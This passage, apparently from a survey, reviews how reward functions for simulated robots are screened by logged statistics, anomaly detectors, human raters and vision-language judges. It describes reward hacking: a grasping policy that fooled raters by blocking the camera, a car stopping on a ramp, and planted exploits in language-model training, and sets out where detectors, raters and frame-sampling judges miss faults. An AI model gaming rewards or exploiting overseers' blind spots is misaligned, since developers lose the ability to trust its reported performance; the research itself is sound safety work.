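A training log doesn't show quantities that nobody recorded. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that learned to walk on rough ground. After Bora removed the penalty on waist rotation, because that penalty came from a robot that turns differently, the waist twisted to its 45-degree limit and stayed there on every step. Every logged statistic improved. The twisted policy had a reward of 27.4 and fell 2.8% of the time, against 25.7 and 5.3% for the corrected version, so a screen on either number would have selected the twisted policy.

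Bora's explanation is that when no term in the reward depends on a joint, the joint's position depends on whatever slight benefit it brings to the rest of the task. If turning further always helps a little, the joint turns until it hits its stop. The example comes from one robot trained by one person, but the argument applies to any reward that leaves a joint out. A designer can easily check for this by logging the range of every joint and looking for one that never moves from its limit, without having to guess beforehand which joint to watch. Generic checks like this catch some exploits that nobody foresaw, but they can't detect harms that the simulator doesn't represent, such as a bruise.

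### Sudden drops in true performance

A score also measures only one policy, trained with one amount of computation, and the same reward can produce a quite different policy when the agent is more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) published the first systematic study of this, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agent's neural network and, in some settings, the length of training, the precision of its actions or the quality of its observations.

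In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The real goal was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the people on the ramp never reached work.

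True performance fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them the fall was abrupt, with the agent switching to a different strategy at some network size. Measurements on smaller agents did little to predict these falls. The correlation between the flawed reward and the true one did little to predict them either, since it was positive in three of the four settings where the researchers report it (all but the merging car). These results add to the concern about screening on partly trained policies, as the Gran Turismo search does.

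Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies without using the true reward. They gave a detector a trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable. The detector ran the unknown policy and measured how far its choice of actions differed from the trusted policy's in the same situations. They tested this on 74 policies, 38 of them problematic, across five tasks.

The researchers report the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad policy a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 50%. The best detector for each task scored between 71% and 89%, but no detector did well on every task. One scored 89% on a traffic bottleneck but 45% on the epidemic task, and another scored 88% on the epidemic task but 57% on a merging task. A user would have to know in advance which detector suits the exploit. In a reward search, which aims to find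 policies that do better than the existing ones, a detector could also flag a policy that has found a better way to do the task, because that policy differs from the trusted one too.

### Detection from training records

More recent detectors use training records. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, combined six such detectors and tested the system on 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and other environments. Experts had labelled 21.3% of the episodes as exploits. The system caught 81.7% of these, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 6% of clean episodes.

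That is a good result, but the base-rate problem applies here too. If only 2% of episodes contained an exploit, about one in five of the detector's alarms would be correct.

The system also depends on information that a screen usually lacks. Two of its six detectors compare the reward earned in training with the true objective, and removing either of them hurt the system more than removing any of the other four. If a screen uses the benchmark score in place of the true objective, these two detectors will miss whatever the score misses. The other four look for signs such as sudden jumps in reward, implausible scores and unusual sequences of actions. A robot arm that presses too hard in every episode might trigger none of them.

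Much of the work from 2026 concerns language models. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in the reward. One model scored the answers of the model in training, and a second added a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Because the researchers knew the score without the bonus, they could tell when each exploit began.

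Two monitors that examined each training step separately missed the exploit in three of six runs, and showing one of them the score did not help. An agent that compared early outputs with late ones found the exploit in all six runs and identified when it began to within 20 steps on average. Every run contained an exploit, so these runs could not measure false alarms, and a monitor that flagged every run would also have detected all six.

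Features whose odds of appearing were about equal in good and bad answers at the start took over after 68 to 116 steps. Features whose odds were roughly half as high in good answers as in bad ones took 460 to 478 steps. A screen that trained each candidate for 200 steps would have ended before three of the six exploits began.

Earlier warning may be possible. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, most failing runs show signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. These include falling randomness in the model's outputs and a sudden drift away from the starting model. However, both unstable training and exploits produce these signs, and a successful exploit may never break the reward curve, since the reward keeps rising. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested what a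 model had learned about the gap between passing a flawed check and solving the task. The results predicted later exploits while visible ones were still rare. The direct version of this test requires the model to answer questions, which a robot-arm policy cannot do.

None of these rates carries over to a reward search in robotics. The closest work, by Shihab and colleagues, assumes access to the true objective.

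### Which quantities to log, and which to select on

Several of Bora's other mistakes were in measurement. In one stage, the humanoid had to lift a leg, and the training program made the exercise harder whenever the average error over the robot's joints was below 0.25 radians. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees, or about 1 radian, but the logged average stayed at 0.06 to 0.07. If one joint out of ten is wrong for 30% of the movement, it adds only 0.3 × error ÷ 10 to the average, so the hip could have been off by more than a full turn before the check failed. Bora points out that a check that passes everything, as this one did, gives no information about skill, and recommends counting how often a check fails. It is also worth counting how many candidates a reward screen rejects.

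Bora's remedy was to log the largest error instead of the average, and to check directly that the lifted foot carried less than 1 newton. During training, the program adds random noise to a policy's actions so that it explores. This noise alone tipped the foot enough to reach 61 to 69% of the target height, but the policy never lifted the foot once the noise was off. Scores should therefore come from noise-free runs. In a balance test, the program pushed all the robots at the same point in their stride, and a gentle push of 0.5 metres per second appeared to topple 88% of them, while a push of 2 metres per second from the same side toppled 50%. Adding more robots would have made the wrong figure more precise without correcting it. Pushing at random times removed the anomaly.

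Logged quantities lose some of their value as evidence once the search selects on them. Suppose the designer of the kettle task logs how many balls land in the bucket. As long as the search doesn't use this count, it is a good check on the official score. If the score is high and the bucket is empty, the policies are exploiting the score. Adding the count to the score improves the search by removing its preference for kettles that never tip. But every winner will then have a high count because the search selected for it, and some may have flung or scooped the balls into the bucket. The designer will need another measurement to distinguish these policies from ones that pour properly.

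A training statistic can stop being an independent check even if it isn't used to rank candidates. Eureka puts its training statistics into the next prompt, so the language model can write rewards that improve any number listed there. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about training language models, where developers use diagnostic measures to decide when to stop training or add them to the training objective. Measures used in these ways can remain useful. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), two detectors still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of known exploits after their readings had shaped the reward during training. However, detecting known exploits is easier than detecting new ones that the training might favour.

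A designer therefore has to decide which of the available measurements to use for screening. Those that capture a known and serious harm belong in the screen, because protecting patients from injury matters more than keeping the force reading independent. Others should stay out of both the ranking and the prompts. For the scratching task, the designer could reject every policy whose peak force exceeds a safe limit, and check Assistax's patient-preference reward only once, after the search has produced a winner.

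## Screening by human raters

A person who watches a humanoid flail along a track can tell that it isn't walking, even if it has earned most of the available reward. Human raters are therefore useful for tasks that nobody can express as a formula. But they usually work from video, which doesn't show force and makes speed and small gaps hard to judge.

### Comments on videos

The simplest way to involve a person is to ask for comments. Text2Reward is an early system in which a language model writes reward code. In its interactive version, a person watches videos of the trained policy and types feedback, which the model uses to revise the reward. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the system doesn't rank candidates, so the person guides the search but doesn't screen candidates.

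Ma and colleagues tried something similar with Eureka. They wanted a humanoid to run with a natural gait, which is hard to write as a formula. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16, and a person's comment replaced the training statistics. The first policy moved in something like a forward squat jump. After a comment about this, the next policy alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck. The third hopped on one foot. In the fourth comment, the person asked GPT-4 to restore its earlier penalty for a low torso. GPT-4 had dropped the penalty from the code, which someone who only watched the videos could easily have missed.

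Twenty students who had no part in the research then watched, in random order, a video of the policy that resulted from these comments and one of the best policy from Eureka's usual search. A large majority preferred the policy shaped by comments, although it ran slightly slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable. The test involved only one pair of policies, but it suggests that comments can remove faults that people see. It is weaker evidence that the gait is safer, because the students judged the same kind of video that had guided the revisions.

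### Pairwise comparisons

REvolve, by Hazra and colleagues, uses people to decide which rewards survive. In every generation, ten volunteers each judge 20 pairs of clips, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. They also tick boxes for aspects that are good or need work, such as lane keeping or smooth steering. The ticks go into the language model's next prompt, and the choices become Elo ratings.

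Every policy starts with a rating of 1500. If policies A and B have ratings a and b, then

expected result for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

After a comparison, policy A's rating changes by 32 × (actual result − expected result), where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A win against an equally rated policy adds 16 points, and a win against one rated 400 points higher adds 29. Hazra and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute scores partly because raters might otherwise have to adjust their scale as the policies improve.

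A search with seven generations needs 1,400 comparisons. If raters watch the two clips in each comparison one after the other, at 30 to 40 seconds per clip, viewing takes 23 to 31 hours in total, or less than half an hour per rater in each generation. Training one generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors, so rating took much less time than training. The bigger inconvenience may be that the search has to wait for ten people after every generation.

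Shorter clips take less time to judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds per answer. An experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. These comparisons trained a model that then supplied the reward, so they served a different purpose from those in REvolve. Clips this short leave out most of an episode, which is a drawback for screening.

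REvolve uses 200 comparisons and 16 new policies per generation, so each new policy appears in at most 25 comparisons on average. A win rate based on 25 comparisons has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. More raters would reduce this random error, but they would not be able to detect a fault that the clips don't show.

Hazra and colleagues tested the results with a new group of raters. In the driving task, a human driver was rated highest at 1586, followed by REvolve's best policy at 1575. A gap of 11 points means raters should prefer the human only about 52% of the time. REvolve with a hand-written fitness formula instead of human raters reached 1529, and an expert's reward reached 1397. REvolve with human raters came first in the other two tasks, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand.

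Its policies also did better on the hand-written formulas. The best humanoid averaged 5.67 metres per second, against 4.71 for the version without human raters. The formulas are a partial check on the raters, because the driving formula penalises collisions and the running formula gives nothing to a humanoid that falls. But the published accounts of REvolve and Eureka's human-feedback test describe no check for failures that the videos could not show.

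### A reversed speed term in a winning reward

The best driving reward from REvolve's human-guided search, which Hazra and colleagues print in full, seems to contain a serious mistake. The car is supposed to drive at 9 to 10.5 metres per second. The code gives its speed a score s, which is 1 in the middle of that range and −1 outside it. It then computes

speed reward = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(2s)).

This formula goes down as s goes up, so the car earns 0.24 points per step at the ideal speed and 1.76 points outside the range, provided it is moving faster than 4.5 metres per second. The code caps the total reward at 1. A car driving at 7 metres per second therefore receives the maximum wherever it is on the road and however jerkily it steers, as long as it doesn't crash. At the ideal speed, it has to earn the other 0.76 points by staying near the centre and steering smoothly.

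If the printed code trained the policy, the car drove well despite the mistake in the speed term, possibly because a crash ends the episode and the car has to avoid crashing to keep collecting reward. The raters could hardly have noticed the mistake, since a car at 8.5 metres per second looks much like one at 9.5, and the hand-written formula gives full marks for any speed from 8 to 11.5. Raters in this kind of screen judge the driving, and one policy that drives well doesn't show that the reward favours good driving.

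Hazra and colleagues also used REvolve's best driving reward to train new policies in two other simulated environments. In one with heavier traffic, the policies lasted 135 steps on average, while the human driver completed all 1,000. The researchers suggest that the car's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, so the reward may not have caused the poor performance. Either way, a near-human rating in the original environment was a poor guide to performance in this one.

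### The robot hand that blocked the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the method that Christiano and colleagues developed, gives an early example of a policy that fooled human raters. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Training on human preferences pushed the policy towards anything that looked like a grasp. A reward screen doesn't train policies this way, but if a candidate reward produced the same behaviour, raters watching from the same angle would probably pass it.

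Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This models lapses in attention reasonably well, and such errors average out with enough comparisons. It doesn't account for errors caused by a camera angle that misleads every rater in the same direction. OpenAI solved that problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

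### Human ratings and benchmark scores

The grasping robot is a single anecdote, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small study of how often human judgement and measured performance diverge. Two of the researchers rated 257 clips of learned policies on 22 simulated tasks. Each clip showed one episode, and the researchers knew that episode's benchmark score. They had chosen clips with a range of scores.

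The raters saw the clip and a description of the task but were not told which method had produced the policy. They rated completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected), each on a five-point scale. The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both rescaled from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means that the clips fall in the same order by completion rating as by benchmark score, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

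| Suite | Clips | Tasks | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| All | 257 | 22 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.76 |

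Agreement was highest on Meta-World, where a robot arm does tasks such as opening a drawer or closing a window, and the result is easy to see. It was lower on MuJoCo, where several scores depend on how far a simulated body travels. The Assistax interval is so wide that the true correlation could be zero or nearly as high as on Meta-World. The HumanoidBench interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers had only two tasks and had to treat clips from the same task as independent.

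The average rating and the average score are almost identical, but only because two large errors cancel out. On Assistax, people rated completion at 0.45 when the score was 0.24. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. The simulator records contact exactly, so the raters were probably wrong here.

On HumanoidBench, raters gave 0.10 where the benchmark score was 0.33. They saw that the robots weren't really walking or crawling, while the reference reward gave credit for staying upright and moving forward. The raters were probably right and the score wrong, so a low correlation with the benchmark doesn't always count against the raters. The correlation on HumanoidBench is also hard to interpret because nearly all the ratings were low and so varied little.

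A designer could catch both errors by requiring a policy to score well and satisfy the raters. An arm that never touches the patient would score too low, and the raters would reject a flailing humanoid. This works only if the raters or the score can detect the problem.

The scratch-itch policy that pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons shows how both can fail. It earned at least 75% of the reference reward, and on video the spike in force might look like only a twitch in a robot arm that is otherwise in the right place. The researchers cite a technical specification for robots that work alongside people and say the force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, is enough to cause severe pain.

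### Agreement and confidence

The two raters agreed fairly well on completion, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.54 on naturalness. These figures come from only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness, because a single person rated about nine clips in ten. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for completion and 0.1 to 0.8 for naturalness, so the difference between the two correlations is uncertain.

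Even on completion, the raters gave exactly the same score to only 42% of the clips they shared. They ordered the clips similarly but used the scale differently. A screen that drops every policy rated below 4, for example, may keep different policies depending on who did the rating. Comparisons like those in REvolve avoid this problem.

Raters who saw a clip again without warning gave it the same completion score 84% of the time, so a second viewing by the same person adds little. If the camera hid the relevant contact, the rater would probably repeat the mistake.

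The naturalness question added some information. Of 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 had low naturalness ratings, and screening on completion alone would have passed them. Naturalness is less useful as a general requirement for passing, because people may disagree about what is natural for a robot arm. On Assistax, the raters reported high confidence in only 47% of their naturalness ratings, compared with 100% on HumanoidBench, where the failures were obvious.

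In this study, the completion ratings that raters gave with medium confidence were the least accurate. They differed from the benchmark score by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.27 for low-confidence ratings and about 0.19 for high-confidence ratings. These differences are uncertain, since the interval for the high-confidence group alone runs from about 0.09 to 0.30. A team with little time that rechecked only the low-confidence ratings would have missed the medium-confidence ones, so the researchers tentatively suggest reviewing both.

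This may still miss hidden exploits. If an arm is in the right place and moves plausibly, a rater has no reason to feel unsure about it. Accuracy here also means closeness to the benchmark score, so a rater who correctly and confidently rejected a flailing humanoid would count as inaccurate if the humanoid's score was high. A team should therefore also check a random sample of confident ratings against the simulator's records of force and contact, instead of rewatching the video.

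### Giving raters better evidence

Camera placement is the first thing to fix. For tasks that involve touch, raters need a close view of the point of contact and a second view from another side. A second view would have exposed the hand in front of the camera, and it can also expose tricks that nobody has thought of. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that some views hid the outcome of the task during preparation for the study, so those clips had to be rendered again. Before a search begins, a designer can test whether raters are able to screen for contact by filming one arm that touches the target and another that stops a centimetre short, then asking raters to tell the two apart.

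Other quantities need an overlay, such as a number or coloured bar on the video showing force or speed. The overlay should keep the highest value on screen, because a one-frame spike at 30 frames a second is visible for only a thirtieth of a second. Checking a fixed force limit doesn't require a rater, so overlays are most useful when the acceptable value depends on the situation. For example, a force that is reasonable for lifting a patient's arm may be far too high for scratching it.

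Raters should also be able to replay a clip, slow it down and jump to the moments of highest force or fastest movement. The raters in the study could pause but not rewind, so they had to wait for the clip to loop. They also saw only one episode per clip. If an exploit occurs in 10% of a policy's episodes, one randomly chosen episode has a 10% chance of including it, and five have a 41% chance. It may be better to show raters the episodes with the most extreme readings along with a few random ones.

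Instructions to raters also matter. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task. REvolve's checkboxes are more specific, but they draw attention mainly to what the designers already had in mind. For a care robot, a form could ask whether the tool touches the skin, whether the patient's arm moves unexpectedly and whether anything else looks wrong.

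Each question should allow the answer "can't tell". In the study of 22 tasks, raters could flag a clip as impossible to judge but did so in only 13 of 313 ratings. In many of the 70 Assistax clips, nobody could see whether the tool made contact. The raters seem to have guessed in many of these cases, and the high average rating suggests they often guessed in the robot's favour. If a rater can't tell whether the tool touches the patient, the designer should check the contact record before passing the reward.

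## Screening by vision-language models

An RDA search on a humanoid task trains 40 policies and records three rollouts of each, giving its VLM 120 clips to judge. Like a human rater, a VLM can recognise that a robot is leaning on a box when it should be pushing with its hands. But many systems show the VLM only a few still images, so it often sees less than a person does.

### Scoring one subtask at a time

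In the package task from Lee and colleagues, a humanoid must walk to a box, stand behind it, place both hands on it and push it smoothly to a target. RDA uses GPT-5 for all writing and judging. GPT-5 splits the instruction into seven subtasks and writes eight candidate rewards with components for each subtask. After training, it judges each rollout from 20 images, the reward function's code and the values of the reward's components over time. It scores each subtask 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success or 0 for failure. Once a subtask fails, later ones also count as failed unless the images or reward values clearly show otherwise.

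A candidate's score is the average over all its rollouts and subtasks. GPT-5 scored one published rollout as follows.

| Subtask | Score | Behaviour that GPT-5 described |
|---|---|---|
| Stand upright | 0.5 | Starts upright, then sinks into a crouch |
| Get behind the box | 1 | Reaches the rear side |
| Place both hands on the rear face | 0.5 | Leans its upper body on the box, with weak and uneven hand contact |
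| Line up with the target | 1 | Moves the box straight towards the target |
| Push while staying balanced | 0.5 | Pushes steadily, but from a crouch |
| Adjust force to keep the motion smooth | 0.5 | Slows down near the target |
| Stop the box within 10 centimetres of the target | 0.5 | Stops very close, but the simulator never registers success |

The average is 4.5 ÷ 7, or 0.64. GPT-5 then chose the subtask that had contributed most to the unintended behaviour, the one about the hands, and rewrote it to require both palms flat on the box throughout the push. It also changed the reward for moving the box, multiplying it by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so a robot that pushes with its torso and leaves a hand hanging earns almost nothing for the movement.

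The repair can still reward a policy whose hands never touch the box, because the published code measures "contact" by distance. The score falls as e^(−5d), where d is the distance in metres from the hand to the centre of the box's rear face. Two hands hovering 10 centimetres behind that point would keep about 60% of the reward for moving the box, even if the torso did all the pushing. Lee and colleagues don't report a policy that did this. But the numbers that GPT-5 receives as evidence come from the candidate reward itself, so if the reward mismeasures contact, that evidence contains the same error.

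Averaging over subtasks can also hide a serious fault. With seven subtasks, failing one completely lowers the score by at most 0.14 if GPT-5 judges the others successful. A policy that does everything well except push gently could score 0.86, while a clumsier policy that fails no subtask outright but only partly succeeds at three scores 0.79. A designer can prevent this by requiring a minimum score on the subtasks that matter for safety.

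### RDA's results and who graded them

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, using the same language model and the same amount of training. They measured success with each benchmark's own check, and alignment by how closely the behaviour followed the instruction. On four HumanoidBench tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for alignment and Eureka scored 0.47, though RDA's success rate was slightly lower, at 0.42. The alignment gap was smaller on 12 tabletop tasks, where a robot arm has fewer ways to reach the goal improperly. RDA scored 0.95 on these and Eureka scored 0.87.

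In the package task, RDA's policies soon delivered the box every time, but they did so by leaning on it, and their alignment was only 0.30. Further rounds raised their alignment to 0.68. Eureka's policies reached 0.28, and policies trained on the hand-written reward reached 0.08.

An ablation, which adds the parts of a system one at a time, used the package task and PlugCharger, a task in which an arm must insert a charger into a socket.

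| System | Alignment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| With training continued from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| With GPT-5's analysis of rollouts as well | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Full RDA, with subtasks | 0.84 | 1.00 |

GPT-5's analysis accounts for most of the improvement. If the figures are simple averages of the two tasks, alignment rose from about 0.34 to 1.00 on PlugCharger and from 0.28 to 0.68 on the package task. More of the gain would then have come from PlugCharger, which Eureka couldn't solve, than from the package task, which it solved in the wrong way. For its analysis, GPT-5 also received reward values from individual steps, whereas Eureka received only summary statistics, so the ablation doesn't show how much the images contributed.

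The larger problem is that another VLM measured the alignment. GPT-4.1 rated five videos per policy from 50 images of each, scoring every video four times on a five-point scale. Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one that ran the search to reduce bias, but they used OpenAI models for both and report no check against human ratings, so a fault that both models miss would not show up in the results.

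The improvement on the package task is still credible, because people can see the difference between throwing, leaning and pushing in the published images. But if a policy pushed hard enough to crush the contents of the box, GPT-5 could select that policy and GPT-4.1 could give it full marks.

The alignment scale is also inconsistent. Lee and colleagues describe dividing the average rating by 5, but the lowest rating is 1, so the lowest possible score would be 0.2. The 0.08 for the hand-written reward must come from some other conversion. This doesn't affect the ranking of the methods if the conversion was the same for all of them.

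### Agreement between VLMs and people

The Gran Turismo study includes the human comparison that RDA lacks. Ma and colleagues took five partly trained drivers from each of ten search rounds, which gave 100 possible pairs. Ten people who knew the game each compared 20 to 30 pairs on video, and at least two people judged every pair. The researchers then checked how often a VLM made the same choice.

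| Judge | Evidence | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | Video | 79% |
| VLM | Video and driving data | 74% |
| VLM | Driving data | 71% |
| VLM | Video | 63% |

Random choices would agree with people half the time, so people exceeded chance by 29 percentage points, the VLM with both kinds of evidence by 24, and the VLM with video alone by only 13. The VLM in this system relied mostly on the numerical driving data. Adding video to that data raised agreement by less than 3 points, which is within the margin of error for 100 pairs.

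Agreement with people is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. The people had only the video, so a VLM that noticed a brief collision in the data could be right to disagree with them. The VLM and the people can also agree and both be wrong when an exploit isn't visible in the clip.

The VLM saw at most about a quarter of each race. The test races had four laps and lasted 10 to 30 minutes, but the judge received only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ended sooner. The system cut this part into 15-second clips at ten frames a second and showed the VLM matching clips of two drivers. The VLM described and compared them, and a language model then read all the descriptions and chose the better driver, with no ties allowed.

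### Limits applied after the search

Ma and colleagues tested whether the final drivers raced with good sportsmanship by measuring how long each one spent touching other cars and how long it was off the track. They set the limits at the worst figures from five copies of GT Sophy, an expert-designed racing agent, and disqualified any driver that exceeded them.

| Version of the search | Who chose between rewards | Who commented on the winner | Runs within the limits |
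|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | VLM | A person | 10 of 10 |
| One reward per round | Nobody | A person | 8 of 10 |
| Without human feedback | VLM | A language model | 3 of 10 |

The difference between ten and three is very unlikely to be chance (about 0.3% by a standard test), but the difference between ten and eight easily could be. A person's comments alone kept most drivers within the limits, but the VLM screen alone didn't.

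This does not mean that the VLM would detect only 30% of bad drivers, because the human comments also influenced how the language model rewrote the rewards, and the VLM could choose only among the drivers it received. The language model that replaced the person also had instructions to describe the driving without calling it good or bad, so the next prompt might mention a collision without identifying it as a problem to fix.

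The limits exposed faults that the loop had missed, partly because a pairwise comparison has no pass mark. If all five drivers in a round cut corners, one still wins, whereas a fixed limit rejects them all. The limits were also applied to 100 four-lap races per driver, so a driver that behaves well on the first lap and badly on the third could win every comparison and still fail the test. However, the researchers kept only the middle half of the races by performance, which could hide rare bad ones. The search never used these limits for selection, so they remained an independent check.

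Some of the failures may have appeared after the last VLM comparison, because the VLM judged only partly trained drivers, while the researchers applied the limits after the full training run. The comparison between versions may also favour the human feedback, because one researcher wrote all the comments and may have been watching especially for collisions and track limits. The system also filters rewards before training, but it probably had too few comparisons for the filter to matter.

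Searches without human feedback sometimes produced an excellent driver. The best one finished roughly 320 metres from the leader, about as close as GT Sophy did. Judging the method by its best run would miss the seven runs that broke the limits.

### Larger errors on high-scoring policies

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards and also served as the VLM judge. The researchers compared completion ratings from Claude and the two human raters with the benchmark scores. The human ratings differed from the scores by about 0.23 on average, whether the policies had low, medium or high scores. Claude was as accurate as the human raters on low-scoring policies and slightly more accurate on medium-scoring ones. On high-scoring policies, its average error nearly doubled to about 0.42.

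The researchers don't report whether these ratings were too high or too low, but most of the error probably comes from underestimates. If "high" means a score above two thirds, a judge using a scale from 0 to 1 can overrate a policy by at most one third, so an average error of 0.42 must include some large underestimates.

If the benchmark scores are right, the VLM is rejecting many good policies. Under the odds rule, this raises the odds of a hidden exploit among the surviving rewards. Suppose a judge passes 90% of hidden exploits, but its pass rate for honest rewards falls from 90% to 45%. These odds double, even though the judge is no worse at detecting exploits.

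The scores may be wrong, since the flailing humanoids earned high scores but deserved low ratings. However, the human raters also gave those humanoids low ratings and still had an average error of only 0.23, so flawed scores are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A more ordinary explanation is that the VLM missed the moment of success. The button-pressing task requires only a single step of contact, so an arm that presses the button and then moves away may look unsuccessful in a series of still images.

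The VLM had also scored the clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and only human inspection revealed the problem. RDA's three scores and the Gran Turismo system's forced choice give a VLM no way to answer "can't tell". A designer can add that option, then include clips with the outcome covered to test whether the VLM uses it. If the VLM still reports success on those clips, its other ratings may also include guesses.

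Asking the same VLM again is a weak remedy, since repeated judging brought no clear benefit in the paper's tests.

### What happens between frames

The judge in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* receives 20 evenly spaced frames per rollout. In a rollout of 1,000 steps, that is one frame about every 50 steps, so the judge sees 2% of the steps. If an event happens at a random time and lasts L steps, up to 50, then

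chance that at least one frame shows it = L ÷ 50.

The judge sees three rollouts of each policy. The table shows how much this helps if the event happens once in every rollout, at unrelated times.

| Length of the event | Chance of appearing in one rollout's frames | Chance of appearing in at least one of three rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2% | 6% |
| 10 steps | 20% | 49% |
| 25 steps | 50% | 88% |
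| 50 steps | 100% | 100% |

These are upper limits on detection, because the judge still has to recognise the event. If the scratching arm pressed with 3,000 newtons for a single step, the judge would have a 2% chance of receiving an image from that step, and that image would not show the force.

Sampling frames at even intervals causes another problem for walking and running. If a robot repeats the same movement every 25 steps, frames taken 50 steps apart always show it in the same pose. A robot shuffling violently could then appear to glide forward with its legs still. Uneven spacing or short bursts of consecutive frames would avoid this.

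The gap is smaller in RDA's humanoid tasks, where 20 images cover 500 steps, or one image every 25 steps. The Gran Turismo system uses ten frames per second, which leaves almost no gap between them, but it omits most of the race. With a limited number of images, a designer has to choose between sampling a short period closely and a long one sparsely.

According to *VARP* (2025), methods that learn rewards from VLM preferences often represent a whole rollout by its final image. That image may be enough to judge whether a box reached its target, but it may not show whether the box was thrown or gently pushed.

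### Misjudged gaits and unfinished assemblies

More frames and more models do not guarantee a correct verdict. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia et al., 2026) searched for rewards that would teach simulated robots to move in a requested style. During the search, Gemini 3.1 Pro watched the rollouts and described what was wrong. Afterwards, three VLMs not used in the search rated the final policies from 1 to 5 for posture and limb coordination. They received views of each robot from three sides and data about falls and flips.

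The researchers also calculated an accuracy for each gait from the simulator's records. The results below are for a four-legged robot told to trot or canter, with rewards from ROOT and five earlier methods.

| Method | Trot: VLM rating | Trot: accuracy | Canter: VLM rating | Canter: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% | 3.61 | 70.5% |
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% | 2.78 | 0.8% |
| CARD | 4.67 | 79.5% | 3.50 | 19.1% |
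| Text2Reward | 4.50 | 78.1% | 2.72 | 67.8% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% | 2.22 | 1.4% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% | 3.22 | 70.8% |

On the trot, the VLMs rated the Language to Rewards policy (9.8% accuracy) above the Text2Reward policy (78.1%). On the canter, they rated CARD (19.1%) above LAPP (70.8%). A screen based on these ratings would have kept the less accurate policy in both cases. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that VLM ratings alone can't establish that a robot's legs are moving in the right pattern.

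The accuracy figures are imperfect too. For trotting, accuracy is the product of scores for survival, speed, foot contacts and smoothness. A policy that scored 0.56 on each would have an accuracy of 9.8%, so a low figure could mean either a mediocre trot at the wrong speed or the wrong gait entirely. The canter figure is easier to interpret because it is the share of strides with the right footfall pattern, adjusted for survival. But the VLMs also rated posture, and a robot can place its feet correctly while moving awkwardly.

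None of these policies had trained on the three VLMs' ratings, and the search had not used those ratings to select them, so the VLMs' mistakes did not result from policies exploiting the ratings. A search that ranked candidates by these ratings would have favoured the policies that benefited from the mistakes.

*ROOT* also contains some of the better evidence that VLM feedback is useful. On three tasks, the researchers removed the search's memory of earlier experiments, and average accuracy fell from 51% to 11%. When they removed the VLM's descriptions as well, it fell to 2%. The simulator measures accuracy, so one VLM approving of another's choices cannot explain the drop. People also preferred ROOT's policies in 51% to 63% of comparisons on the same three tasks, excluding ties, though 51% is hardly a preference.

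When a VLM supplies the reward itself, the policy is much more likely to learn to exploit the VLM's mistakes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot arm trained to assemble a nut, with a VLM judging whether it had succeeded. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task, because the VLM often reported success too early. The paper proposes adjusting the VLM's prompt with a few demonstrations to reduce false positives.

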